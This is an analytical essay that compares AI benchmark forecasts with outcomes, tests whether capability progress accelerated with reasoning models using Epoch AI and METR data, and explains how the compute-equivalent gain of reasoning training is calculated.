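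Epoch AI puts the median of the earlier FrontierMath forecasts, made by people who had not seen o3, "around 30%" below the final result of 40.7%. It puts the median of the later forecasts, made by people who had seen o3, around 10% above that result. These must be percentage points, because a median 30 per cent smaller than 40.7% would be about 28%, and Binksmith and colleagues report that o3's 24% had already exceeded the earlier median. The two medians were therefore roughly 11% and 51%.

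o3 had thus passed the median pre-o3 forecast for December 2025 in December 2024, a full year early.

o3's score of 24% is the clearest case in the survey of a reasoning model beating expectations, but it came from OpenAI's own testing. When Epoch AI tested the released o3, it recorded a top score of about 18.7%. Binksmith and colleagues had also marked OpenAI's figure as unconfirmed because they did not know how much o3's answers had cost.

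A score of 18.7% is still well above 11%, so the forecast was far too low on either figure. However, outsiders could not test o3 until OpenAI released it in spring 2025, so on independent evidence alone the forecast was exceeded about eight months early rather than twelve. Epoch AI's own tests also produced the final 40.7%, so the gain after o3 was 22 points on a consistent measure, compared with 17 if we start from OpenAI's figure.

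Not every reasoning model did well on FrontierMath. In the preliminary tests that AI Digest showed to respondents, o1-preview scored 1%, the same as GPT-4o. Those scores came from a single trial per model. With repeated attempts, o1-preview solved a few problems more reliably than other models. Still, people who answered in early December had seen one reasoning model score about the same as GPT-4o, which makes their low forecasts easier to understand.

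Some forecasts made before o3 was announced were too high on the other four benchmarks. Cotra registered hers on 13 December 2024, about a week before the announcement. She overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, but still came third in the survey. Whether reasoning models arrived "sooner than forecasters expected" therefore depends a good deal on which forecasters and which benchmark we choose.

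### Large misses before reasoning models

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned forecasts of progress on four benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The best score on MATH, one of the four, was then 6.9%. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022. On that day Google published results for Minerva, a language model it had fine-tuned on a large amount of mathematical text. Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH.

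The forecast was about 38 points below Minerva's result. The same forecasters had predicted a little over 50% for June 2025, so the result came about three years early. It was also in the far tail of their probability distribution. Both misses are larger than those on FrontierMath before o3, although Minerva was not a reasoning model.

Some of the error could have come from the contest itself, because Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range a forecaster could enter. The publication date was also a matter of luck, since a paper released one day later would not have counted for 2022. But Eli Lifland, who took part, thought the result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety Forecasting, a separate group with a good record, for an unrestricted forecast of the MATH score in 2026. Minerva's 2022 score was at about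 the 75th percentile of that forecast for 2026.

The forecasts for the other three benchmarks were closer to the results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, the forecast was 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Progress was somewhat faster than expected in recognising actions in videos and somewhat slower in classifying images altered to fool the model.

After this first round, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares them with the results. The best score on MATH was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best on MMLU was 86.4%, at the 66th. He had slightly overestimated the MATH score and underestimated the MMLU score, but both were well within his range.

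Steinhardt judged that the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, also did well. It was a little more optimistic than he was, and over the following months it became too optimistic about MATH. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows a median forecast of 76.3%, with the middle half of the probability between 70.7% and 79.5%. The result was below that range. Hypermind's forecasters did better on MATH this time, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution.

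Forecasters underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU in 2022, but in 2023 only some forecasters did, and only on some questions. Later reviews have oversimplified these results. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that forecasters underestimated progress again in 2023, and gives Steinhardt's MATH forecast as an example. The result fell at the 41st percentile of that forecast, below the median, so the forecast was slightly too high. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly describes the whole experiment as showing systematic underestimation.

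The sequence resembles what happened with o3 two years later. One result shocked forecasters, they raised their expectations, and their next forecasts were roughly right or a little too high. This similarity suggests that the FrontierMath surprise was not specific to reasoning models.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on the risks in question and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. They answered forecasting questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other where they disagreed. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known.

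Four of these concerned AI benchmarks or competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
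| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The numbers are the probabilities participants gave to the outcomes, not scores or the share of people who guessed correctly. For the benchmarks, Steinhardt explains that the tournament asked for a distribution of possible scores in 2024 and 2030, and the table shows how much of the 2024 distribution covered the outcome. The outcome has to be a range of scores, because a smooth distribution gives almost no probability to any exact score. The institute's summary does not define the range, but the natural reading is "a score at least as high as the one achieved". For the Olympiad, participants forecast the year in which an AI would first win gold, so the figure is the probability that this would happen by July 2025, when it did.

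On this reading, 50% would mean that the median forecast was exactly right. The experts' 43.5% for QuALITY is close to that. Their 25% for MMLU is hardly a failure, because a well-calibrated forecaster should expect results at least this high a quarter of the time. The superforecasters' figures are much worse, and all four forecasts missed in the same direction. But one general improvement in language models would raise all four results at once, so these misses provide less evidence than four independent ones would.

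The probabilities do not measure how many points or months a forecast was off by. A 9.3% chance could come from a forecast that was slightly too low with a very narrow range of uncertainty, or from one that was much too low with a very wide range.

According to Steinhardt's account, the superforecasters' first-stage 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%. Minerva reached 50.3% at about the same time, and the superforecasters raised their forecasts afterwards. The experts' final median was about 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's own. Minerva's result therefore made the first-stage forecast look too low two years before o1.

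The Olympiad result was the least expected and the most closely connected with reasoning models, as it came ten months after o1-preview. Superforecasters and experts had made their predictions about two years before anyone released a reasoning model. Their low probabilities show that they did not foresee the result, but not how much of it was due to reasoning training.

Across the tournament's 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. Most of the questions were unrelated to AI, so the result is weak evidence about which approach predicts benchmarks better.

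### Forecasts for 2026

Cotra's next set of forecasts, published on Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, allows a partial check on a year when reasoning models were already standard. One forecast was for METR's 50% time horizon at the end of the year. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. The longest horizon when she published was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Her median forecast for December was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. The median implies a fivefold increase in a year, or a doubling about every five months.

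She wrote in August on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that by early March this forecast already seemed clearly too low to her. She had pointed out in January that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately, so the test may not be able to show how far too low the forecast was.

She also forecast a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single number. The leading model had scored 154, and the top score had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Her forecast therefore matched another year of that trend, and a result close to 169 would mean that progress on this measure had neither sped up nor slowed down.

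For tasks that are harder to put on a scale, Cotra made ten yes-or-no predictions. She gave five tasks about an 80% chance that AI would be able to do them by the end of the year, and five harder ones about 20%. By 13 August, AI systems had clearly achieved two of the easier five. One model had beaten a Pokémon game, and several systems had earned full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, including on the hardest problem. They had probably achieved a third, making a simple visual novel. They had not clearly achieved any of the harder five, although Cotra considered the prediction about publishable mathematics "beaten in spirit".

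Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the three or four successes by mid-August were only slightly ahead of an even pace. Her probabilities implied about five out of ten by December (four of the easier tasks and one of the harder). She also used two AI models to help score the predictions, and she acknowledged that easily specified tasks tend to be easier for AI. The strongest evidence for her conclusion comes from mathematics, where answers are easy to check and reasoning training works best.

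### Why an early date does not show a saving in compute

A model can reach a score early because its developer used more training compute than expected, as with the hypothetical Model M, or because the developer used better methods. The date alone is not enough to tell which. Suppose a forecaster expects the compute of the largest training runs to grow fivefold a year, and better methods to double what each unit of compute achieves each year. "Effective compute", the amount the old methods would need for the same result, would then grow tenfold a year. The forecaster predicts a score for January 2027, and a model reaches it in July 2026.

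Six months of growth at this rate is a factor of √10, or about 3.2. In July 2026, effective compute must therefore have been 3.2 times what the forecaster expected for that month. Several combinations would produce this:

- The developer used 3.2 times as much compute as expected, with methods no better than expected.
- The developer used the expected amount of compute, with methods 3.2 times as efficient as expected.
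- Compute and methods were each about 1.8 times as good as expected.

The date is the same in all three cases. Only the second and third involve an unexpected efficiency gain, and that gain need not come from reasoning training.

For the same reason, one can't convert the six months on Cybench into a compute saving. Training compute grows by a factor of 1.6 in six months if it doubles every nine months, and by a factor of 2.2 if it grows fivefold a year. These factors describe the usual growth in training compute and don't depend on how much the winning model used.

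Forecasters underestimated spending on training runs. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, which compares the persuasion tournament's forecasts with Epoch AI's figures, reports that the median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* adds that the tournament's forecast had proved inaccurate before the deadline. The forecast must have been too low, because the maximum spent to date can only rise.

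The participants also expected spending to grow slowly afterwards. The superforecasters' range for yearly growth was 6% to 11%, compared with 34% to 91% in Epoch AI's model. Their range is derived from forecasts up to 2050, so it may understate the growth they expected in the first few years. People who expect small training runs tend to expect low test scores too, so some of the surprise on MATH and MMLU may have come from budgets that were bigger than expected.

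The superforecasters were also cautious about algorithmic progress. Their range implied that better algorithms would make training 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI's range was 1.6 to 4.5 times. These figures cover all algorithmic improvements, not just reasoning training.

The causes of improvement are hard to separate even when a forecast is good. Steinhardt's median forecast for MATH was close to the result, but the likely sources of improvement he had listed in advance were incomplete. The record-setting system of 2023 was a fine-tuned GPT-4. In his review, he attributed its gain partly to a better and probably larger base model, and noted that he had forgotten that larger models also get more training data. He thought another large part of the gain came from fine-tuning on worked solutions, which the system's developers had intended only to make the format of its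 answers consistent.

Elicitation can change when a benchmark score is reached, even without any change in training. Soon after the 2023 deadline, researchers reported 84.3% on MATH for GPT-4 when it could write and run code. The forecast's rules did not allow a calculator, so the official result remained 69.6%. Both systems were built on GPT-4, and the difference of almost 15 points is about as large as the forecast error on Cybench.

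Cybench may be a similar case. Pimpale and colleagues' low- and high-elicitation forecasts for it were only 11 points apart, compared with 33 on SWE-bench Verified. They attributed the smaller gap to hardly anyone having yet tried to get the best performance out of models on Cybench. If developers made that effort during 2025, scores would have risen faster than the curve even if training methods had not changed. The size of this effect is unknown because the best scores of 2024 and 2025 came from different harnesses.

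The late result on SWE-bench Verified is just as ambiguous. Reasoning training may still have saved compute there, since the delay could have come from developers spending less than expected or from faulty questions in the test. To infer efficiency from a score, we would need the model's training compute and the score of a comparable model without reasoning training, measured under the same conditions.

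## Whether progress sped up when reasoning models arrived

Forecasts made before o3 may have been too low because forecasters misread an unchanged trend, or because the trend became steeper. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing the pace of progress before and after reasoning models appeared. In this section, "earlier" means at an earlier calendar date, and all rates are per calendar year.

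Epoch AI's April 2026 report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* looks for a speed-up on four measures and finds one on three. For those three, the best predictions came from fitting a separate trend line to reasoning models.

### The four measures

- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with an added result for GPT-3.5 that takes the series back to March 2022.
- METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale, so that a constant doubling time appears as a straight line.
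- A mathematics index, which Epoch AI built from MATH level 5, OTIS Mock AIME, FrontierMath and the competition results on the site MathArena.
- An index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code and earn a score for how accurately the code classifies data.

The researchers built the last two by fitting Ho and colleagues' S-curve in ability minus difficulty to single questions instead of whole benchmarks. They then rescaled the mathematics index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as on the ECI.

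### Looking for a break in a trend

Extra parameters always let a curve fit past data more closely, so a close fit is weak evidence of a break in the trend. Epoch AI instead judged eight curves by how well they predicted scores left out of the fit. In the curves' formulas, t is the number of years since the first observation and the other letters are constants.

| Curve | Formula | Kind of progress |
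|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and rate |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break | At most one change of rate, at the best-fitting date |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rate rises by a constant amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rate rises as a power of time |
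| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Acceleration at a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Rate becomes infinite at time t₀ |

The researchers used an expanding-window test, which works like Pimpale and colleagues' backtest but adds one model at a time instead of a whole group. Suppose an index stands at 100, 102, 104 and 106 at half-year intervals, and then at 113, 120 and 127. A single line fitted to the first four values predicts 108 for the fifth, which is 5 points too low. Adding the fifth value gives a prediction of 114 for the sixth, and adding the sixth gives 121 for the seventh, both 6 points too low. The line gets steeper, but its predictions stay too low because it is still fitted to the four values from the slower period. A separate line for the new period can't predict anything until it has two values, 113 and 120, but it then predicts 127 exactly.

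For the same reason, nobody could have used the reasoning split in June 2024, when there were no reasoning models to fit.

Epoch AI measured the forecast errors at several lead times and chose six months as the main one. It considered this long enough to count as forecasting but short enough for data covering only a few years. The first fits ended in January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML.

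With so few models, a single odd result can decide which curve performs best. To check for this, the researchers reran the comparison, dropping one observation at a time, or a consecutive tenth of the data when it was in daily form. They added any curve that beat the overall best one in at least 5% of these reruns to the set of best-performing curves. With 20 or fewer observations, a curve qualifies if removing just one model puts it ahead. Epoch AI describes the check as approximate, not a formal statistical test.

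The pace of releases could also distort the result, since a developer that releases models more often sets more records. Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, one of which draws a straight line between successive records so that frequent releases don't look like faster progress. Epoch AI reached the same main conclusions with all four.

### A jump and a steeper slope

Across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, a separate trend line for reasoning models gave the best fit overall. That line started above the old trend and rose about two to three times as steeply. On any one measure, several curves that bend upwards fit about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate, and the evidence for some acceleration is stronger than the evidence for this particular shape.

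In a later analysis with data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. The best non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. On 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for non-reasoning models was at about 132.6. The gap of about 4.7 points equals nearly nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

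The faster pace showed no sign of fading in these data by mid-2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, close to the line's 162. No model had beaten it by mid-August, when the line had reached 164.5, but its score was still inside the 90% range for the next record. If the line continues, it will reach 169.9 at the end of 2026, almost the same as Cotra's forecast of 169.

Epoch AI counted seven named models up to GPT-4.5 as reasoning models, along with every model after it. All 13 models on the reasoning line seem to belong there, but the non-reasoning line stops in February 2025. After that, the comparison can't distinguish reasoning models from recent models in general.

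### The exception

A single straight line gave the best predictions on the WeirdML index. Epoch AI suggests that the test's format may explain this. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on working under such tight limits.

If that is right, the other three measures sped up partly because developers trained models for the kinds of tasks they contain. These tasks are mostly programming and mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. The three measures also test overlapping skills, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

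But the WeirdML data could also be too limited to show a break. They include only about a year of models from before reasoning training, and the first fit in the test already included models released up to four months after o1-preview. A doubling of the rate is hard to detect when the slow period is so short. The result is a reason to doubt that the speed-up was general, but it can't establish that the rate of progress on this kind of work stayed the same.

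Evidence from less tidy tasks points the same way. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 capability update, covers work related to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Without 2023 scores on the same tasks, these results show the level of ability but not whether it has been rising faster.

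### METR's time horizon

The time horizon has a longer history than the other measures, because METR has estimates for models going back to GPT-2 in 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) published a new version with 228 tasks instead of 170 and gave these doubling times:

| Period | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

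METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023, so the first row hardly changes. An 89-day doubling time means a 17-fold increase in a year, compared with less than fourfold at 197 days. The difference between the old pace and the new one must be even larger, because the 197-day figure covers the whole period since 2019, including the fast recent years.

The measured trend depends heavily on the tasks, though. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. These revisions make the trend steeper, although the models had not changed. METR also had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Its 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and it gave no interval for the 89-day figure.

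In March 2026, METR corrected its calculation, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, as it explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The correction is too small to remove the acceleration. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and the fast rate gives about six doublings in a year and a half, so the doubling time lengthens from 89 to roughly 94 days.

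*METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, gives the same series a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025. Newsroom America, relaying *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026, gives four months for the original version of METR's plot.

Estimates for single years are less stable. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. By these estimates, progress in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, was only slightly faster than usual. Greenblatt also noted that much heavier reinforcement learning had not produced a very large jump.

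*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, another LessWrong post, independently tests for a break. The author compared a single line with a piecewise one using the BIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The author repeated the comparison a few thousand times, each time removing a random 20% of the points, and found that the piecewise line clearly fitted better. As the author says, the apparent break could still be an artefact of how METR measures time horizons.

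Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, identifies one possible artefact. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes a person. Fithian re-estimated the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty barely changes between tasks that take a person about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. An AI therefore needs to improve much less to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

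The leading models crossed this easy stretch of the time-horizon scale around the time reasoning models arrived, which makes it harder to tell whether progress sped up. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes in February 2025. Some of the rapid growth in between could come from the scale itself.

Measuring only growth above 30 minutes avoids this problem. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, doubling about every 113 days. That is slower than the 89-day figure but much faster than the long-run pace, so the easy stretch explains only part of the speed-up.

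Sources also disagree about whether the fast pace will last. One suggestion in *METR Time Horizons* is that the horizon at an 80% success rate stagnated after GPT-4, rose quickly as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to its earlier slope after o3. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, however, describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmark horizons exaggerate progress on real work. He says the length of task that AI completes with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implies. Growth looks faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March, and 35% of tasks twice as long in October. If the mix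 of tasks was similar in both months, the length of task they could complete with 23% success more than doubled in seven months, which is consistent with both METR's old pace and its new one.

### April or September 2024

The estimated date of the speedup makes it harder to credit reasoning models. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, fitted two lines that meet at a breakpoint to the scores of the 17 models that set a new ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025. Of the 5,000 breakpoints tested, the best fit was 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Progress averaged 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it.

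Two lines scored moderately better than one on BIC, at 47.0 against 50.4, where lower is better. When the researchers resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines scored better about 80% of the time. The 90% interval for the increase in speed runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for its date runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. That whole date range comes before the first reasoning model.

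However, the method may have made the date too early. It requires the two lines to meet, so it can't represent a sudden jump. Epoch AI's later analysis allowed a jump, and extending its two lines back until they meet shows how ruling one out could move the date. The lines were 4.7 points apart on 12 September 2024, and their slopes differ by about 7.8 points a year, so they meet 4.7/7.8 = 0.6 years earlier, in early February 2024.

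If scores jumped in September and only then began to rise faster, a method that has to join the two trend lines would tend to put the break months too early, so the April date is compatible with a change in September. On METR's time horizon, Epoch AI's method found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, a month after o1-preview's release. Neither date is precise enough to show whether progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, and a release date is only a rough guide to when a developer began using a technique.

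### Non-reasoning models also improved faster

The non-reasoning models' scores are better evidence that the speedup started early. Their average gain of 6 points a year covers two very different periods. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later Claude 3 Opus set a new record with only 126.5. A year after that, GPT-4.5 scored 137.6. A line through the nine record-setting models from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5 rises by about 11 points a year, not far below the 14 for reasoning models.

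Part of this rise came before any reasoning model was available. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scored 3.5 points higher than Claude 3 Opus, which was less than four months older. The early scores are uncertain, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fixed score of 130 is above Claude 3 Opus's entire 90% interval of 122.1 to 128.9. The flat year before Claude 3 Opus is more doubtful because GPT-4's interval is even wider. That year also followed GPT-4's large advance, so a comparison that starts in early 2024 begins from a low point.

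With that caveat, the steeper slope looks less specific to reasoning models than a ratio of 14 to 6 suggests. Scores were already rising faster in the first half of 2024, which could have been due to larger training budgets, better data or more reinforcement learning of the ordinary kind. There is no way to tell which from the scores.

### Other changes at the same time

Epoch AI points out that several things changed within a few months of each other. Developers used more reinforcement learning after pre-training, models began to write out long chains of reasoning, and the compute spent on each answer grew. Spending on AI was also rising. Each of these would produce a break at about the same date, so a more precise date would not show which was responsible.

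The date of a change in the trend can rule out some explanations. If progress sped up in April 2024, the release of o1-preview in September did not start it. And if the speed-up is confined to tasks with checkable answers, it is less likely to be fully explained by a cause that should improve everything equally, such as a general increase in pre-training compute. WeirdML is useful evidence for this reason, despite its short history.

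Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with R1 helps isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the two models share their pre-training and came out 25 days apart. V3 scored 133.1 on the ECI and R1 scored 139.7, and their 90% intervals do not overlap. The 6.6-point gap is larger than the jump between Epoch AI's two lines and equals about a year of progress at the old non-reasoning rate.

On METR's original tasks, V3 had a time horizon of 18 minutes and R1 had one of 27 minutes, though the intervals overlap heavily. The increase is about half a doubling, or three and a half months of progress at the long-run pace. The same training improved one measure much more than the other.

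The pair supports the idea that reasoning training, together with the longer answers it produces, caused a jump on the ECI, but it has little bearing on the slope, because a single new method raises scores only once. For the pace to stay higher for almost two years, developers had to keep improving the method or putting more resources into it, and those resources could run short. *METR Time Horizons* leans towards this reading and treats the faster growth as possibly temporary.

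### A second speed-up

Progress may have sped up a second time in late 2025, but the proposed cause is different. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The factor was 1.9 on Anthropic's own capabilities index, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that number very uncertain. Reasoning models were already standard throughout the faster period, so their arrival can't explain it.

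Like the first break, this one may be a one-time jump or a faster rate of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that a single jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with no other change in pace, could explain the results from public models alone. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's report rule that out.

The size of the effect again depends on the choice of tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that Mythos was on trend according to outside estimates of its score on Epoch AI's index, the ECI, but represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно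 выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), only slightly faster than the 14 points a year on Epoch AI's own index.

METR could comment on the cause because Anthropic gave it data on compute and on unreleased models. But Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Epoch AI had only public scores and release dates for the 2024 break.

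## How the efficiency gain from reasoning training is calculated

Calculating the efficiency gain from reasoning training requires an estimate of how much more training compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's score. Scores and release dates alone can't show this. Ho and Berg made the estimate for Epoch AI in August 2025, and their work is the source of the "roughly ten times" figure. In this section, "earlier" means at less training compute, which includes only pre-training, not reasoning training or the compute used to answer questions.

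### The definition

Ho and Berg's measure is the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set it out as a way to compare techniques that improve a model after its initial training. Such techniques help on different tests, where equal gains in points can mean unequal progress, so Davidson and colleagues converted every improvement into training compute:

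- Take a model trained with compute C, where C is the least compute that reaches its score.
- Apply the technique to a model with the same C and measure the new score.
- Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need for the new score.
- Divide: CEG = C′/C.

C′ is hard to determine because usually nobody has trained a model without the technique that exactly matches the improved model's score. If a larger model without the technique still scores lower than the improved one, the ratio of their compute gives a lower bound on the efficiency gain. Otherwise, researchers estimate C′ by fitting a curve to the scores of ordinary models, as Ho and Berg did.

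The result depends on the models used for comparison. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of about 9 for chain-of-thought prompting on some mathematics tests, using Google's PaLM models. With a set of Anthropic's models and mostly less mathematical tests, they got gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven tests. They attributed part of the difference to the largest PaLM model, which was trained on too little text for its size. Scaling up to that model improved scores less than it should have, which made prompting look more valuable by comparison. On an eighth test, the larger Anthropic model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation gave a meaningless 0.05.

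One could also define the gain as the reduction in compute that leaves the score unchanged. The two definitions agree only if the technique reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale.

### The calculation step by step

Ho and Berg began with one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-curve from pre-training compute to benchmark score. This is the same kind of curve that Pimpale and colleagues fitted. With C in FLOP, it is

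s = σ(a + b·log₁₀ C)

The slope b is how much the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(s/(1 − s)), rise with each tenfold increase in compute.

They then paired a reasoning model R with the ordinary model B that they thought it was built on. Solving the equation for C gives the compute at which the curve reaches R's score, s_R:

C* = 10^((ln(s_R/(1 − s_R)) − a)/b)

The last step is to divide by the base model's compute:

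CEG = C*/C_B

For example, suppose a family's smaller model used 4 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 27%, and its larger one used 4 × 10^25 FLOP and scored 50%. Log-odds rise from −1 to 0 over one tenfold increase in compute, so b is 1. A reasoning version of the larger model scores 75%, or log-odds of 1.10. The curve reaches that level at 10^1.10, or about 12.5, times the larger model's compute, which is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The CEG is therefore about 12.5.

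The ordinary models in the comparison already write out some of their working, because Epoch AI's standard prompt for GPQA Diamond told models to think step by step before answering. The CEG therefore measures what reasoning models add to ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. It includes the effects of both their training and their longer answers.

### The results

On GPQA Diamond, Ho and Berg estimated that o1-high (o1 at its highest reasoning setting) had a CEG of about 9 over GPT-4o. They repeated the calculation for OTIS Mock AIME and MATH level 5, the other two tests with enough data, and for o1-preview, o1-medium and o3-high, which they also compared with GPT-4o.

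For Anthropic's models, Ho and Berg compared the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", a mode in which it reasons at length first. Anthropic described the model without this mode as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Ho and Berg assumed it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training added.

The estimated gains for both companies were between 1 and 100, with a central value of around 10. A gain of 1 means that reasoning training is equivalent to no extra compute, while a gain of 100 is larger than the compute difference between GPT-4 and any training run known at the time. The gain also varied by test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens, it was four times as high on OTIS Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. The GPT pairs gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH, while the Claude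 pairs gained more on MATH.

Others tend to drop the range when they repeat the estimate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* states, without giving a range, that reasoning models achieved a gain of 10 on the three tests.

Ho and Berg thought that, at least on these benchmarks, the gain might be larger than that from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. That now looks doubtful. In a 2026 overview for Epoch AI, Ho cites experiments in which replacing an older design with a modern Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 26 in very small training runs, and the reduction was still growing as the runs got larger.

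A gain of 10 is not unusual for improvements made after pre-training. Davidson and colleagues found gains above 5 for most of the techniques they surveyed and above 20 for many, but most of those techniques helped with a narrower set of tasks. They also expected each further technique to add less when applied to the same task, so the gains can't simply be multiplied together.

### Why the slope matters so much

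In the example above, the smaller model scored 27%. If it had scored 38% instead, its log-odds would be −0.5, so b would be 0.5. The curve would then need 2.2 tenfold increases in compute to reach 75%, and the CEG would be 157 instead of 12.5. This difference comes entirely from changing an older model's score by 11 percentage points, while the reasoning model and its base stay the same.

When the base model lies exactly on the curve, the formula reduces to

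CEG = 10^((ln(s_R/(1 − s_R)) − ln(s_B/(1 − s_B)))/b)

Because b divides the exponent, halving it squares the gain.

Real data produce a difference of this size. Epoch AI's GPQA trend across all developers rises by 12 points per tenfold increase in compute. The S-curve's steepness at a score of 50% is b/4, so b is about 0.48. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o scored 50.6% on this test and o1 scored 77.3%, a rise of 1.20 in log-odds. With a slope of 0.48, that rise corresponds to more than 300 times the compute. If the curve includes the 25% guessing rate and keeps the same steepness at 50%, the multiple falls to about 120.

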